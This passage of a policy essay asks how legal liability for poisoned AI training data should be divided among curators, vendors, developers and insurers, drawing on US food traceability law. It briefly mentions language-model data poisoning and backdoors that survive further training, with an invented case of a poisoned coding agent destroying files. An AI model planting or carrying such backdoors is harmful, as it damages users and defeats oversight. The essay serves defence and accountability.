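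Better tracing can make suppliers less careful. Dong, Jiang and Xu (2023), in *Impact of Traceability Technology Adoption in Food Supply Chain Networks*, modelled a chain with three tiers. Full traceability saves clean food from disposal, which creates value for everyone, but each buyer can respond by paying its supplier less. The supplier at the top of the chain then has less to gain from preventing contamination, and the overall risk can rise. In the model, all the firms benefited when there were many suppliers at the top. The more worrying case is a small annotation company that depends on one large developer, which could demand detailed records and cut the price at the same time.

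### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A university publishes a free dataset of programming examples, some of which an unknown outsider has poisoned. A vendor cleans the dataset and sells it to a developer for $200,000. The developer trains a coding agent on it, and the agent destroys customers' files, causing $12 million in losses. The university can't pay damages. The vendor has $5 million, the developer can pay the whole amount, and nobody finds the outsider.

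Suppose the vendor could have spent $30,000 on a check that cut the chance of this loss from 2% to 1%. On average the check would prevent $120,000 of harm, so it would be worth doing. But a vendor that considers only its own costs will run the check only if it bears a large enough share of the loss.

| Rule | Developer pays | Vendor pays | What the check saves the vendor, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
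| Developer alone is liable; its claim against the vendor can't exceed the fee | $11.8 million | $0.2 million | $2,000 |
| Joint liability at 60/30/10; the two solvent parties cover the university's share | $8 million | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Default liability; the vendor can't name its source | $7 million | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Default liability; the vendor names the university | $12 million | Nothing | Nothing |

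The victims receive the full $12 million in every row only because the developer has enough money to pay. If the developer had $6 million, the victims would be left $5.8 million short under the rule in the top row. Joint liability would let them collect the vendor's $5 million as well, reducing the shortfall to $1 million.

### Strict liability for the developer alone

A victim can usually find the developer, which also chose the data, tested the model and decided what uses to sell it for. The choice of use matters because the same data can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. Sheh and Geappen note that a dataset from unknown authors may be an acceptable risk for teaching a model ordinary language but unsuitable for specialised terms or critical tasks. A volunteer who publishes a dataset can't know what a developer intends to use it for.

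*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends strict liability on historical grounds. American courts adopted it for products in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove that a manufacturer had been careless, and opaque AI systems create the same difficulty. Courts have since moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings, where the claimant may have to show that a better design was possible. A statute should therefore state that a victim of a poisoned model need not show this. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours dividing responsibility according to how much of a task the person and the AI each controlled, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence needed to determine this is unavailable.

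The drawback is that the vendor loses at most its $200,000 fee, so it would not spend $30,000 on a check that saves it $2,000. A large developer would probably insist on the check in the contract, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

The cap also discourages investigation. If tracing the fault to the vendor cost the developer $300,000, the developer would lose $100,000 by doing so. It might instead just repair its own model, while the vendor went on selling the poisoned dataset to others. A rule that makes the developer alone liable therefore needs a separate duty to investigate and report.

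### Negligence for every party

Negligence is the fairest rule for an honest curator, and courts can raise the standard of care as detection methods improve. A firm that meets the standard avoids all liability, which gives it a strong reason to comply. Bahalou Horeh and colleagues also describe Shavell's argument that full compensation under strict liability can make consumers careless. A user who expects to recover every loss may not keep backups or limit what an agent can delete. But a strict liability rule can address this by reducing compensation for victims who were partly at fault, as the EU directive does.

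If the university, the vendor and the developer in the invented case all took the usual precautions, nobody would be negligent and the victims would bear the whole $12 million. This could happen often with poisoning, since a few hundred documents can get past reasonable filters.

Negligence would also be hard to prove, because the victims would have to show what each firm should have done and failed to do, using records that the firm itself kept. A vendor that recorded a failed hash check and ignored it would lose, while one that never ran the check might leave no evidence. A negligence rule would encourage firms to keep good records only if courts treated missing records as a sign of carelessness.

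### Joint liability with contribution

Under joint liability, the victims can recover the full amount from any liable party, which can then seek contribution from the others. In the invented case, the percentages assign $7.2 million of the $12 million to the developer, $3.6 million to the vendor and $1.2 million to the university. Since the university can't pay, the developer and the vendor split its share two to one, in proportion to their own shares. The developer adds $0.8 million and the vendor $0.4 million, for totals of $8 million and $4 million.

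The vendor now has a reason to run the check, which costs $30,000 and saves it $40,000 on average. The developer still bears two thirds of the loss, so it has a reason to test the data again. This is the only rule in the table that always leaves both companies with a substantial share of the loss.

The usual complaint is that a party with little fault may have to pay for everyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, gives an example with $100,000 of damage. A business that deployed an AI system is 20% at fault, the user is 70% at fault and has no money, and the victim is 10% at fault. The victim's award is reduced by $10,000, and the business pays the remaining $90,000. A university with a modest endowment would reasonably fear having to pay other parties' shares in the same way. The law could avoid this by letting victims claim the full amount only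 from businesses that sold the data or the model, and limiting everyone else's liability to their own share.

Setting each party's percentage in court would be expensive. No court has experience dividing blame between a vendor that skipped a check and a developer that trained on the unchecked data, and each side would hire experts. A statute could set starting shares and let a party argue for different ones. The shares would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would make the cost of liability predictable enough to insure.

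The law must also decide whether the $200,000 cap in the vendor's contract limits contribution. If it did, the developer would again pay $11.8 million and joint liability would change nothing for the vendor. At a minimum, the cap should not apply to contribution for losses that third parties suffered.

Under joint liability, a party that has paid needs good records to claim contribution from the others. However, a vendor's own records can count against it. One solution is to add an unnamed source's share to that of the party that can't name it. The vendor would then pay $4.8 million, or 40% of the loss, if it had no record of the university, and $4 million if it had one, so the record would save it $800,000 after a loss.

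### Paying by default if the source is unknown

Default liability makes a supplier liable for the loss unless it can name its own source. The EU's rule for distributors works this way, and many American states have something similar. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *735 ILCS 5/2-621*, a company sued over a product it didn't make must file a sworn statement identifying the manufacturer. A shop or distributor that has done nothing wrong can then leave the case. *Sellers Beware* (Sweeny, 2018) counts 26 other states with a similar exception. Alabama, by contrast, generally protects sellers, but a statute reproduced by FindLaw allows a claim against them if the victim has searched diligently and still can't identify the manufacturer.

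These rules reward keeping the records an investigator needs, and the duty can pass up the supply chain until it reaches the source or someone who can't name their supplier. In the hypothetical case, a vendor that can't name the university loses all of its $5 million, and the developer covers the remaining $7 million. The vendor would pay nothing if it could name the university, so at a 2% chance of such a loss, the record is worth $100,000 to it in advance.

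The weakness is that once the vendor has the record, it pays nothing whether or not it checked the data, so it has no reason to spend $30,000 on the check. It might even prefer to buy from sources that can't pay, since they are often cheap. The developer then bears the full $12 million.

American courts have already faced this problem. Martin Cassidy sued China Vitamins, which had supplied a product it did not make. The company left the case after identifying the Chinese manufacturer. According to the Illinois Courts, Cassidy then won a default judgment of more than $9 million against the manufacturer but could not collect it. The trial court refused to bring China Vitamins back into the case, holding that Cassidy had not proved the manufacturer was unable to pay.

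Illinois law lets a claimant bring the seller back into the case if the manufacturer no longer exists, is beyond the reach of the state's courts or can't pay the judgment, as Wilson Elser's *Even the Great Wall of China Can't Hide a U.S. Distributor* (2015) explains. Sweeny reports that a court decision made this easier. The AI LEAD Act, the US bill that would treat AI systems as products, would apply the same idea to businesses that deploy someone else's system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, an otherwise blameless deployer would leave the case if the developer is before the court and solvent.

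Bringing the vendor back would restore its reason to check the university's data, but it would pay the same $5 million whether it named the penniless university or had kept no records. A better rule would charge the vendor its ordinary share of $4 million if it names an insolvent source, and the whole loss if it names no source. Because the vendor has only $5 million to lose, having the record would save it $1 million. If the law also required it to carry $12 million of insurance, the record would save $8 million, although most of that saving would go to its insurer.

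The rule must also define what counts as naming a source. For a purchased dataset, it should require the seller and the lot code. For a scraped page, the author may be unknown, so the address, collection time and hash should be enough. Otherwise every web crawl would make its curator liable by default. A name given without evidence should not count, because a vendor could otherwise blame a university whose dataset it had never used.

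### A safe harbour for good records

A safe harbour protects a party from some liability if that party meets conditions set in advance. Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* proposes one for the company that pretrains a model. The company would have to document its data sources, look for anomalies, guard against poisoning, test its own defences, plan for incidents and report to its board. A court would then presume that the company was not negligent if biases, memorised private data or backdoors entered the model during pretraining. A claimant could overcome the presumption by showing that the company knew of a specific risk and failed to maintain the control designed for it. Developers who fine-tune the model would be liable for faults they introduced.

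This gives firms a reason to build records before anything goes wrong, and defines what records are enough. The proposal also puts responsibility on the company that controls pretraining, because later developers often can't see or repair what happened there. But passing a checklist can easily replace actual safety, as it did in the audit of Jensen Farms. Attackers will also read the checklist to find what it leaves out.

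A presumption of careful conduct doesn't protect a developer against a strict liability claim, because care is irrelevant to such a claim. The Stanford proposal itself compares a backdoor to a manufacturing defect, the kind of defect for which American law is strictest. If legislators extended the presumption to strict liability claims, the victims in the invented case could lose their $12 million because the developer had kept good records.

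It would be safer to leave victims' rights unchanged and limit only what businesses can recover from each other. A vendor might qualify for this limit by keeping a hashed copy and a source record for every lot, answering investigators on time, and warning its customers within the recall deadlines once it had notice of a fault. A vendor that had known about the poisoning would lose the protection.

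The size of the protection still affects how much care vendors take. If a qualifying vendor owed at most five times its fee, it would pay $1 million in the invented case and the developer would pay $11 million. The check would save the vendor only $10,000, so spending $30,000 on it would no longer be worthwhile. Because the safe harbour weakens the financial reason to do the important checks, it has to require them directly. Regulators would need to update the conditions often, perhaps yearly, as new attacks appear.

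### When nobody finds the source

Market-share liability divides a loss among all the companies that might have caused it. California's Supreme Court adopted it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Daughters of women who had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer, and after so many years they often couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market, unless a manufacturer could prove it hadn't made the pills in question.

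DES pills were interchangeable, so each company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Datasets differ in how much risk they carry. A vendor that supplied 40% of a model's training text may have supplied no poisoned documents, while another sold a few hundred examples that caused the whole fault. Dividing liability by market share would make large, careful suppliers pay far more than a small, careless one.

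The method could still work for a narrower problem. Suppose investigators have found the poisoned documents and know that three vendors delivered copies, but the developer's records don't show whose copies it kept. The court could divide the vendors' part of the loss in proportion to the number of copies each delivered. A vendor with complete hash lists could avoid paying by proving that the documents were never in its lots, which gives vendors another reason to keep the lists.

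A compensation fund can pay even when investigators find nothing. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A fund for contaminated models could collect a levy from developers. It would be most useful when the developer is bankrupt, or when the harm comes from published weights that nobody can trace to a responsible company.

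If the fund paid first, however, developers would lose most of their reason to be careful. With 100 equal contributors, the hypothetical loss would cost each developer $120,000, whether or not it had caused the loss. A precaution that cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point would save the developer about $1,200. The fund should therefore pay only what victims can't recover elsewhere, charge more to developers with poor records, and take over the victims' right to sue in case someone later identifies the source.

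### Contracts and insurance

Vendors and developers will try to change any legal rule by contract. A developer might demand an unlimited indemnity from its vendor, which is a promise to cover all of the developer's losses. In the invented case, that promise would be worth no more than the vendor's $5 million. Large developers could extract the same promise from annotation companies with almost no assets, and might then overestimate their protection.

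Caps cause the opposite problem when the stronger party made the mistake. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that the AI LEAD Act would stop developers from imposing terms that waive the rights of businesses using their systems. This would protect a developer's customers, but a vendor could still cap what it owes a developer. A data law could allow caps on ordinary commercial losses but forbid them for contribution claims, deliberate concealment, and losses that follow an ignored recall notice.

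Insurance would make many of these rules more credible, because it could pay damages that a small vendor can't afford. SARE, an American programme for sustainable farming, says a growing number of food retailers require suppliers to hold at least $1 million of product liability cover. It also warns that many growers wrongly believe their general farm policy covers illness from contaminated produce.

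Insurers can also make their customers more careful. *Using Insurance to Regulate Food Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) draws on Timothy Lytton's interviews with 35 insurance professionals about farms that grow fresh produce. The interviewees described advising farms on safety and raising a farm's premium until it corrected a problem. Lytton thinks insurers' inspections are more reliable than audits that growers pay for, because an insurer that overlooks a hazard may have to pay for the outbreak. But the premiums on cheap policies don't cover the time that inspections and advice take, so most small and medium-sized farms don't receive these services.

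Data insurance would probably have the same gap. A developer buying a large policy could expect an insurer to examine its records, while a small annotation company would get a standard-form policy with a low limit. Lytton suggests that smaller farms could form risk pools or receive subsidies to buy better cover. Small vendors could do the same.

An insurer also has little reason to inspect a supplier that will probably never face a claim. Smoley, writing for the produce trade, reports the view that a grower is as likely to be struck by lightning as to have an illness traced to the farm. Data suppliers are in a similar position today. Insurers will ignore their precautions until traceability makes claims against the suppliers realistic.

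Poisoning is also difficult to insure against because one dataset can contaminate many models at once. If 50 developers had bought the invented vendor's dataset and each caused the same loss, the total would be $600 million. An insurer that covered several of them would face all their claims together, so it might exclude poisoning from its policies or set a low limit. A government guarantee for losses above a certain amount could keep cover available, but premiums should still depend on each firm's own precautions.

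Insurance can also end an investigation too soon. The Cato Institute (2026) discusses Lytton's proposal that people harmed by contaminated manure should sue the cattle feedlots it came from. Such suits are rare partly because food companies that have received an insurance settlement have no reason to pursue the polluter. A developer whose insurer pays the $12 million might likewise lose interest in finding the vendor. The law could require anyone who settles a claim over a contaminated model, including the insurer, to give the affected lot codes to the authority, even if the settlement amount stays secret.

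### Auditors and recall costs

An auditor that passes a poisoned dataset should be liable only if it was careless, because even a thorough audit can miss 250 documents in a billion. Strict liability would expose an auditor with a $20,000 fee to a $12 million loss, and few auditors would accept the work. Under a negligence rule, an auditor would still be liable if it signed a report without running the tests the report described. Auditors would also need insurance, which would give their insurers a reason to examine how they work.

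Recall costs are separate from the victims' losses and can be just as large. A developer may have to retrain its model and refund customers, while a vendor with clean data may lose sales because buyers no longer trust similar datasets. In farming, the USDA Risk Management Agency commissioned a study, at Congress's request, of whether crop insurance could cover growers who can't sell their produce because of a recall.

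Who pays for a recall affects how soon anyone admits that one is necessary. A developer that must bear the entire cost of retraining may delay admitting it. If the developer could pass all of that cost to the vendor, the vendor would have a strong reason to hide the first sign of contamination. A reasonable compromise would have each firm pay its own recall costs when everyone reports promptly, and make a firm that concealed a fault or ignored a notice pay the extra costs it caused.

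### What unpaid curators should owe

The university in the invented case earned nothing from its dataset, yet joint liability would assign it $1.2 million of the loss. Victims would gain little, because the university can't pay. Other universities might stop publishing data, and developers would then have to rely more on private collections that outsiders can't inspect. Since developers and vendors profit from free datasets, they should bear the university's share from the start.

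A curator that is completely exempt from liability has nothing to lose and may do nothing to prevent poisoning. To reduce that risk, an unpaid curator could keep its protection only if it did not knowingly publish harmful data, provided a contact address, and responded to any well-documented report by removing the file or posting a warning. The first business to use the dataset would do the more expensive work of hashing, checking and recording it.

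The exemption should cover only independent curators. Otherwise a vendor could pay a volunteer group to publish its riskiest data, download it again and name the group as the source. A curator that a vendor or developer funds or directs should count as part of that company, and the company should be liable for the curator's data.

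## Getting the rules obeyed

However legislators divide liability, the rules depend on firms keeping records, and a duty to keep them may go unenforced for years. The US Food Traceability Rule, the source of the lot codes described earlier, became law in 2022, but no company has yet had to comply with it.

### A rule still waiting to start

Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in December 2010. The act gave the FDA one year to list high-risk foods and two years to propose record-keeping rules for them. The agency missed both deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026). In 2018 two advocacy groups, the Center for Food Safety and the Center for Environmental Health, sued. The FDA settled by accepting court-ordered deadlines. It published the proposed rule in September 2020 and the final rule in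 November 2022.

Companies had until 20 January 2026 to comply. In March 2025 the FDA announced that it intended to move the date to 20 July 2028. It formally proposed the change that August in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025), which would move the date only "if finalized". Some later accounts describe the change as complete.

In November 2025, Congress passed the spending law that ended a government shutdown. Section 780 forbids the FDA to use money from that law to administer or enforce the rule before 20 July 2028 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). It also directs the agency to look for "additional flexibilities" on lot codes, which led to the proposals for code ranges discussed earlier.

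Because Section 780 restricts only the money in that one law, Congress has to renew it for the bar to last. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December 2026. In late November, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Stopgaps usually keep the previous year's conditions. On 7 December, however, negotiators still had no deal, according to *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026), so the future of Section 780 was undecided. If Congress dropped it before the FDA had made the new date final, January 2026 would still be the legal deadline. Even then, the FDA would be unlikely to start inspections immediately, because it had asked for the delay.

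The FDA wasn't ready either. It needs a computer system to receive and combine companies' records, and it began building one in 2022. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in January 2026 that the system was still not in place. The FDA now expects to finish it by July 2028.

### The argument over the delay

The FDA's main reason for the delay is that a company can pass on a lot code only if its supplier provides one. Very few firms expected to be ready by January 2026, and even well-prepared ones worried about their suppliers' data. The FDA therefore rejected a phased start, in which some types of firm would have to comply before others. If five firms handle a product in turn and each independently has a 90% chance of passing on the code correctly, the code reaches the shop only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 80% per firm, that falls to 33%.

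Industry groups also object to the cost. FMI, the trade association for food retailers and wholesalers, argues in its *Discussion Paper on Identifying Additional Flexibilities* (2026) that distributors would in practice have to track every case, which the 2010 act forbids the FDA from requiring. It adds that companies would have to keep duplicate records for shipments between their own sites. FMI expects many small and medium-sized firms to be unable to afford the investment, and says food prices could rise. A bill described in SeafoodSource's *Safe Food Coalition opposes effort to delay* would exempt restaurants, shops and warehouses from lot codes.

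The FDA's own central estimates are higher for the delay's lost benefits ($112 million a year) than for its savings in compliance costs ($73 million). But the estimates range from $8 million to $322 million for the benefits and from $5 million to $308 million for the savings, which is too wide to show whether the lost benefits exceed the savings.

The Safe Food Coalition, an alliance of consumer and food-safety groups, asked Congress in August 2026 to repeal the funding bar. In its letter, the coalition called lot codes the "linchpin" of the system (Food Safety Magazine, *Congress Urged to Prevent FDA Traceability Rule Delay*, 2026). It also complained that one-step records lead to overly broad warnings, such as the 2018 romaine lettuce warning (Beach, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the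 romaine outbreak of 2018–2019 cost between $276 million and $343 million.

Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that shortens a traceback. His law firm represents many victims of the 2026 lettuce outbreak, so he has a financial interest in records that identify whom to sue. He blames much of the delay in that investigation on shipping records that "likely" lacked a matching code. The FDA traced the lettuce to a processor about a month after the first illness, and some of that month would have passed anyway while people fell ill and waited for test results. Lot codes might have helped more with finding out how the parasite reached the lettuce, which the FDA couldn't determine, because they could have narrowed the search to particular farms.

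The cost objection is weaker for data because software can attach the codes. Companies would still depend on their suppliers, but delaying the rule for everyone puts those that prepared early at a disadvantage. They have paid for systems that their competitors don't yet need, and they may wait next time.

### Large buyers

A funding bar restricts only the regulator. According to the coalition's letter, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart had built the FDA's requirements into their traceability programmes before the delay. Suppliers to these chains may therefore have to provide the records whatever Congress decides.

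Buyers can also ask for more records than the law requires. Some businesses told the FDA's advisers that customers might request records for every food, not just those on the high-risk list. A traceability programme also doesn't ensure that a recall works. The FDA sent warning letters to four chains, including the same three, about recalled ByHeart formula left on shelves, although infant formula is not on the high-risk list.

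Developers could make lot codes a condition of buying data, and vendors would have to comply or lose the sale. Governments and large companies could set similar conditions when they buy models. A defence ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a coding agent until its developer showed it could trace a random sample of the training data. This would work poorly for free datasets, because the volunteers who provide them aren't selling anything.

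### Inspections and fines

Inspectors can find missing records before anyone is harmed, but the food rule covers about 484,000 establishments. Visiting 1% of them each year would take more than 4,800 inspections. State officials, who share the work, told the GAO that they needed clear guidance to enforce the rule consistently. Far fewer companies train large models, so one specialised team could examine every major developer each year.

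The FDA generally can't fine a food company for missing traceability records. It has to ask a court for an order or seek a prosecution, and it can't do either against farms that break the record-keeping rules. A data regulator should be able to impose fines itself, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

The size of the fine should depend on how often the regulator checks. Let C be the amount a firm saves each year by keeping no records, including any damages it avoids because nobody can trace a fault to it. Let q be the chance that the regulator catches it that year, and F the fine. Breaking the rule is unprofitable only if

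qF > C

If a firm saves $2 million by not keeping records and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $10 million to deter it. If the regulator checks every firm every year and always notices missing records, any fine above $2 million is enough. Frequent checks are therefore especially useful for regulating small vendors, which might go bankrupt before paying a large fine.

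### Prosecuting managers

American food law can punish managers who did not know about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the national supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had relied on his staff to deal with the problem. The court held that a manager is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent, but a manager can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

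Park's fine was $250, but later penalties under this doctrine have been heavier. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran the Iowa egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

The sentences in the Peanut Corporation of America case were far longer because prosecutors proved fraud. The company had sent customers certificates declaring its products free of salmonella when tests had found it or nobody had tested. In 2015 a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the chief executive, to 28 years in prison and his brother Michael, a food broker, to 20. Mary Wilkerson, the quality assurance manager, received five years for obstruction of justice.

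A data law could treat a forged provenance record or an invented test result as fraud of this kind. The Park doctrine would suit the duty to keep records, since an executive can make sure the company's software attaches lot codes. Applying the doctrine to the poisoning itself would be too harsh, because even a careful executive may be unable to prevent it. Personal liability could also tempt managers to hide a fault, so the law should reduce or waive the penalty for managers who report faults promptly.

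### What exemptions leave uncovered

The food rule's exemptions for small operators cover many businesses but little food. The table gives the FDA's estimates.

| Type of business | Share exempt | Their share of the sector's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Produce farms | 63% | 1% |
| Egg producers | 98% | 1% |
| Fish farms and other aquaculture | 40% | About 3% |
| Shops and restaurants | 19% | About 1% |

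The FDA concluded that these exemptions would not limit its ability to trace food. It now also intends to exempt certain restaurants and other small businesses with revenues of $250,000 to $1 million, according to *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026). The agency held a public meeting on 6 November and took written comments until 6 December, according to the schedule in *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* (Marler, 2026).

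Non-profit status, like sales, is a poor guide to the risk from data. The food rule exempts non-profit food establishments, but a similar rule for data would exempt the organisations behind Common Crawl, Wikipedia and LAION-5B.

Placing the duty on the first business to take in a free dataset, as proposed earlier, would cover most of this material but leave two gaps. The first arises when a volunteer merges, say, twenty datasets made by other volunteers without recording which documents came from which. A business that downloads the result can save it, hash it and assign it a code, but a traceback will end at the merged file. The second arises when hobbyists fine-tune a model and publish the weights. If no business was involved, nobody had a duty to record the data.

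Large hosts could narrow both gaps, because many volunteers publish through them. When someone uploads a dataset or model, the host's software could hash the files, assign a code and prompt the uploader to list the datasets and models they used. The volunteer would only have to supply that list. Some lists would be wrong or missing, but the host would still have a dated, fixed copy and an account to contact.

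### Which data to cover first

The FDA chose foods for its high-risk list by scoring them on factors such as past outbreaks, severity of illness, likelihood of contamination and cost to society. A data regulator could similarly consider what the model will be able to do, how easily outsiders can add material to a source, and how many developers use that source. It should update its list faster than the FDA, which plans to revise its own about every five years and gives companies two years to prepare for each addition.

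A phased start is more practical for data than for food. A shop can't recreate a code that its distributor failed to pass on, but a developer can hash whatever data arrives and give it a new code. If an intermediary kept no records, an investigator may still be able to match the developer's hashes with the original curator's. The duties can therefore begin with developers, where most investigations will start, and later extend to their suppliers. The timetable below is a proposal.

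| Start | Data covered | Who keeps the records | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | Post-training data for agents that can run code or handle money | Developers and paid vendors | Small datasets, known suppliers, severe harm |
| After two years | New web crawls, snapshots and other pretraining data | Developers, commercial curators and large hosts | One source can affect many models |
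| After three years | Other new data for models supplied commercially | The same parties, plus smaller vendors | Harm is usually less severe |
| When next used for training, after the second year | Datasets assembled before the rules began | The developer using them | Origins may have to be inferred |

The second stage must not be delayed long, because backdoors planted in pretraining survived later training on clean data in the OLMo 3 experiments. To avoid a delay as long as the FDA's, the statute should set the dates and include a default that applies if the regulator misses its deadline for writing detailed rules. Developers would then have to follow the page-level minimum in the UK's code of practice, recording the address and time of collection. Future legislators could still repeal the law or postpone it, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems, but the regulator's slowness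 alone would not stop it from taking effect.

### Testing with mock tracebacks

A mock traceback is a rehearsal in which investigators choose a product and try to trace it through the real records. In 2011 and 2012 the Institute of Food Technologists ran two such pilots for the FDA, one on tomatoes and the other on chicken, peanuts and red pepper used in processed foods. Working with more than 100 organisations, the investigators started from several points of sale and looked for a common source. They found that many companies' software could already support some tracing, but poor communication and the lack of a shared vocabulary made the source hard to identify.

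Congress has asked for more tests. Section 780 requires "hypothetical data intake exercises" to check the FDA's own system. A House committee also wanted four pilots to find out whether investigators could trace food without lot codes from restaurants, shops and warehouses. Such pilots could provide better evidence of the codes' value than either side has offered so far.

For data, an inspector could draw 300 random documents from a developer's training set and give the developer 24 hours to identify each document's source lot and every change made to the document. The inspector would then check the answers against the suppliers' records. If 1% of the documents were untraceable, the chance of drawing 300 traceable ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% are untraceable. The inspector should draw separate samples from web pages, purchased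 data and model-written text, since good records for one could hide bad records for another. In a second test, the inspector would start with a vendor's lot code and ask which models were trained on that lot.

Both tests may miss data that the developer leaves off the list from which the inspector draws the sample. To detect such omissions, the regulator could arrange with a vendor to include a few harmless marked documents in a delivery without telling the developer. Months later, it would ask the developer what had happened to them. The developer should find each one either in the training set or in the record of what its filters removed.

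### Who inspects, and how to reach suppliers abroad

In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious body to inspect developers of general-purpose models, because it can already enter their premises and copy their records. No American agency has an equivalent role, so Congress would have to create or choose one. Each inspector should test its system for receiving records before anyone has to send them.

The regulator also needs stable funding. A levy on developers would make it less dependent on the annual budget, although Congress could still forbid it to spend the money on enforcement. Courts could also enforce the rules. The law could let judges presume that a model was defective if its developer's records were missing, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does when record-keeping is a mandatory safety requirement. Firms would then have a reason to keep records even if Congress barred the regulator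 from acting.

The FDA can refuse entry to imported food if the companies behind it break the traceability rule. Data cross borders without passing a checkpoint, so any refusal has to happen when a developer acquires them. A developer that sells models in the regulator's market should have to obtain foreign vendors' records and produce them on request. If a vendor refuses to cooperate, the developer should not use that vendor's data in a covered model. A foreign developer should have to appoint a local representative who can produce the records on time.

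The rules should treat anonymous authors differently from anonymous sellers. Many useful web pages and Wikipedia edits come from people who don't give their names, and requiring identification would exclude their work without stopping an attacker who lies. For this material, the record proposed earlier for scraped pages should be enough if the content is checked more strictly. A business that sells data has no comparable reason to hide its identity, and developers should not be allowed to buy from anonymous sellers.
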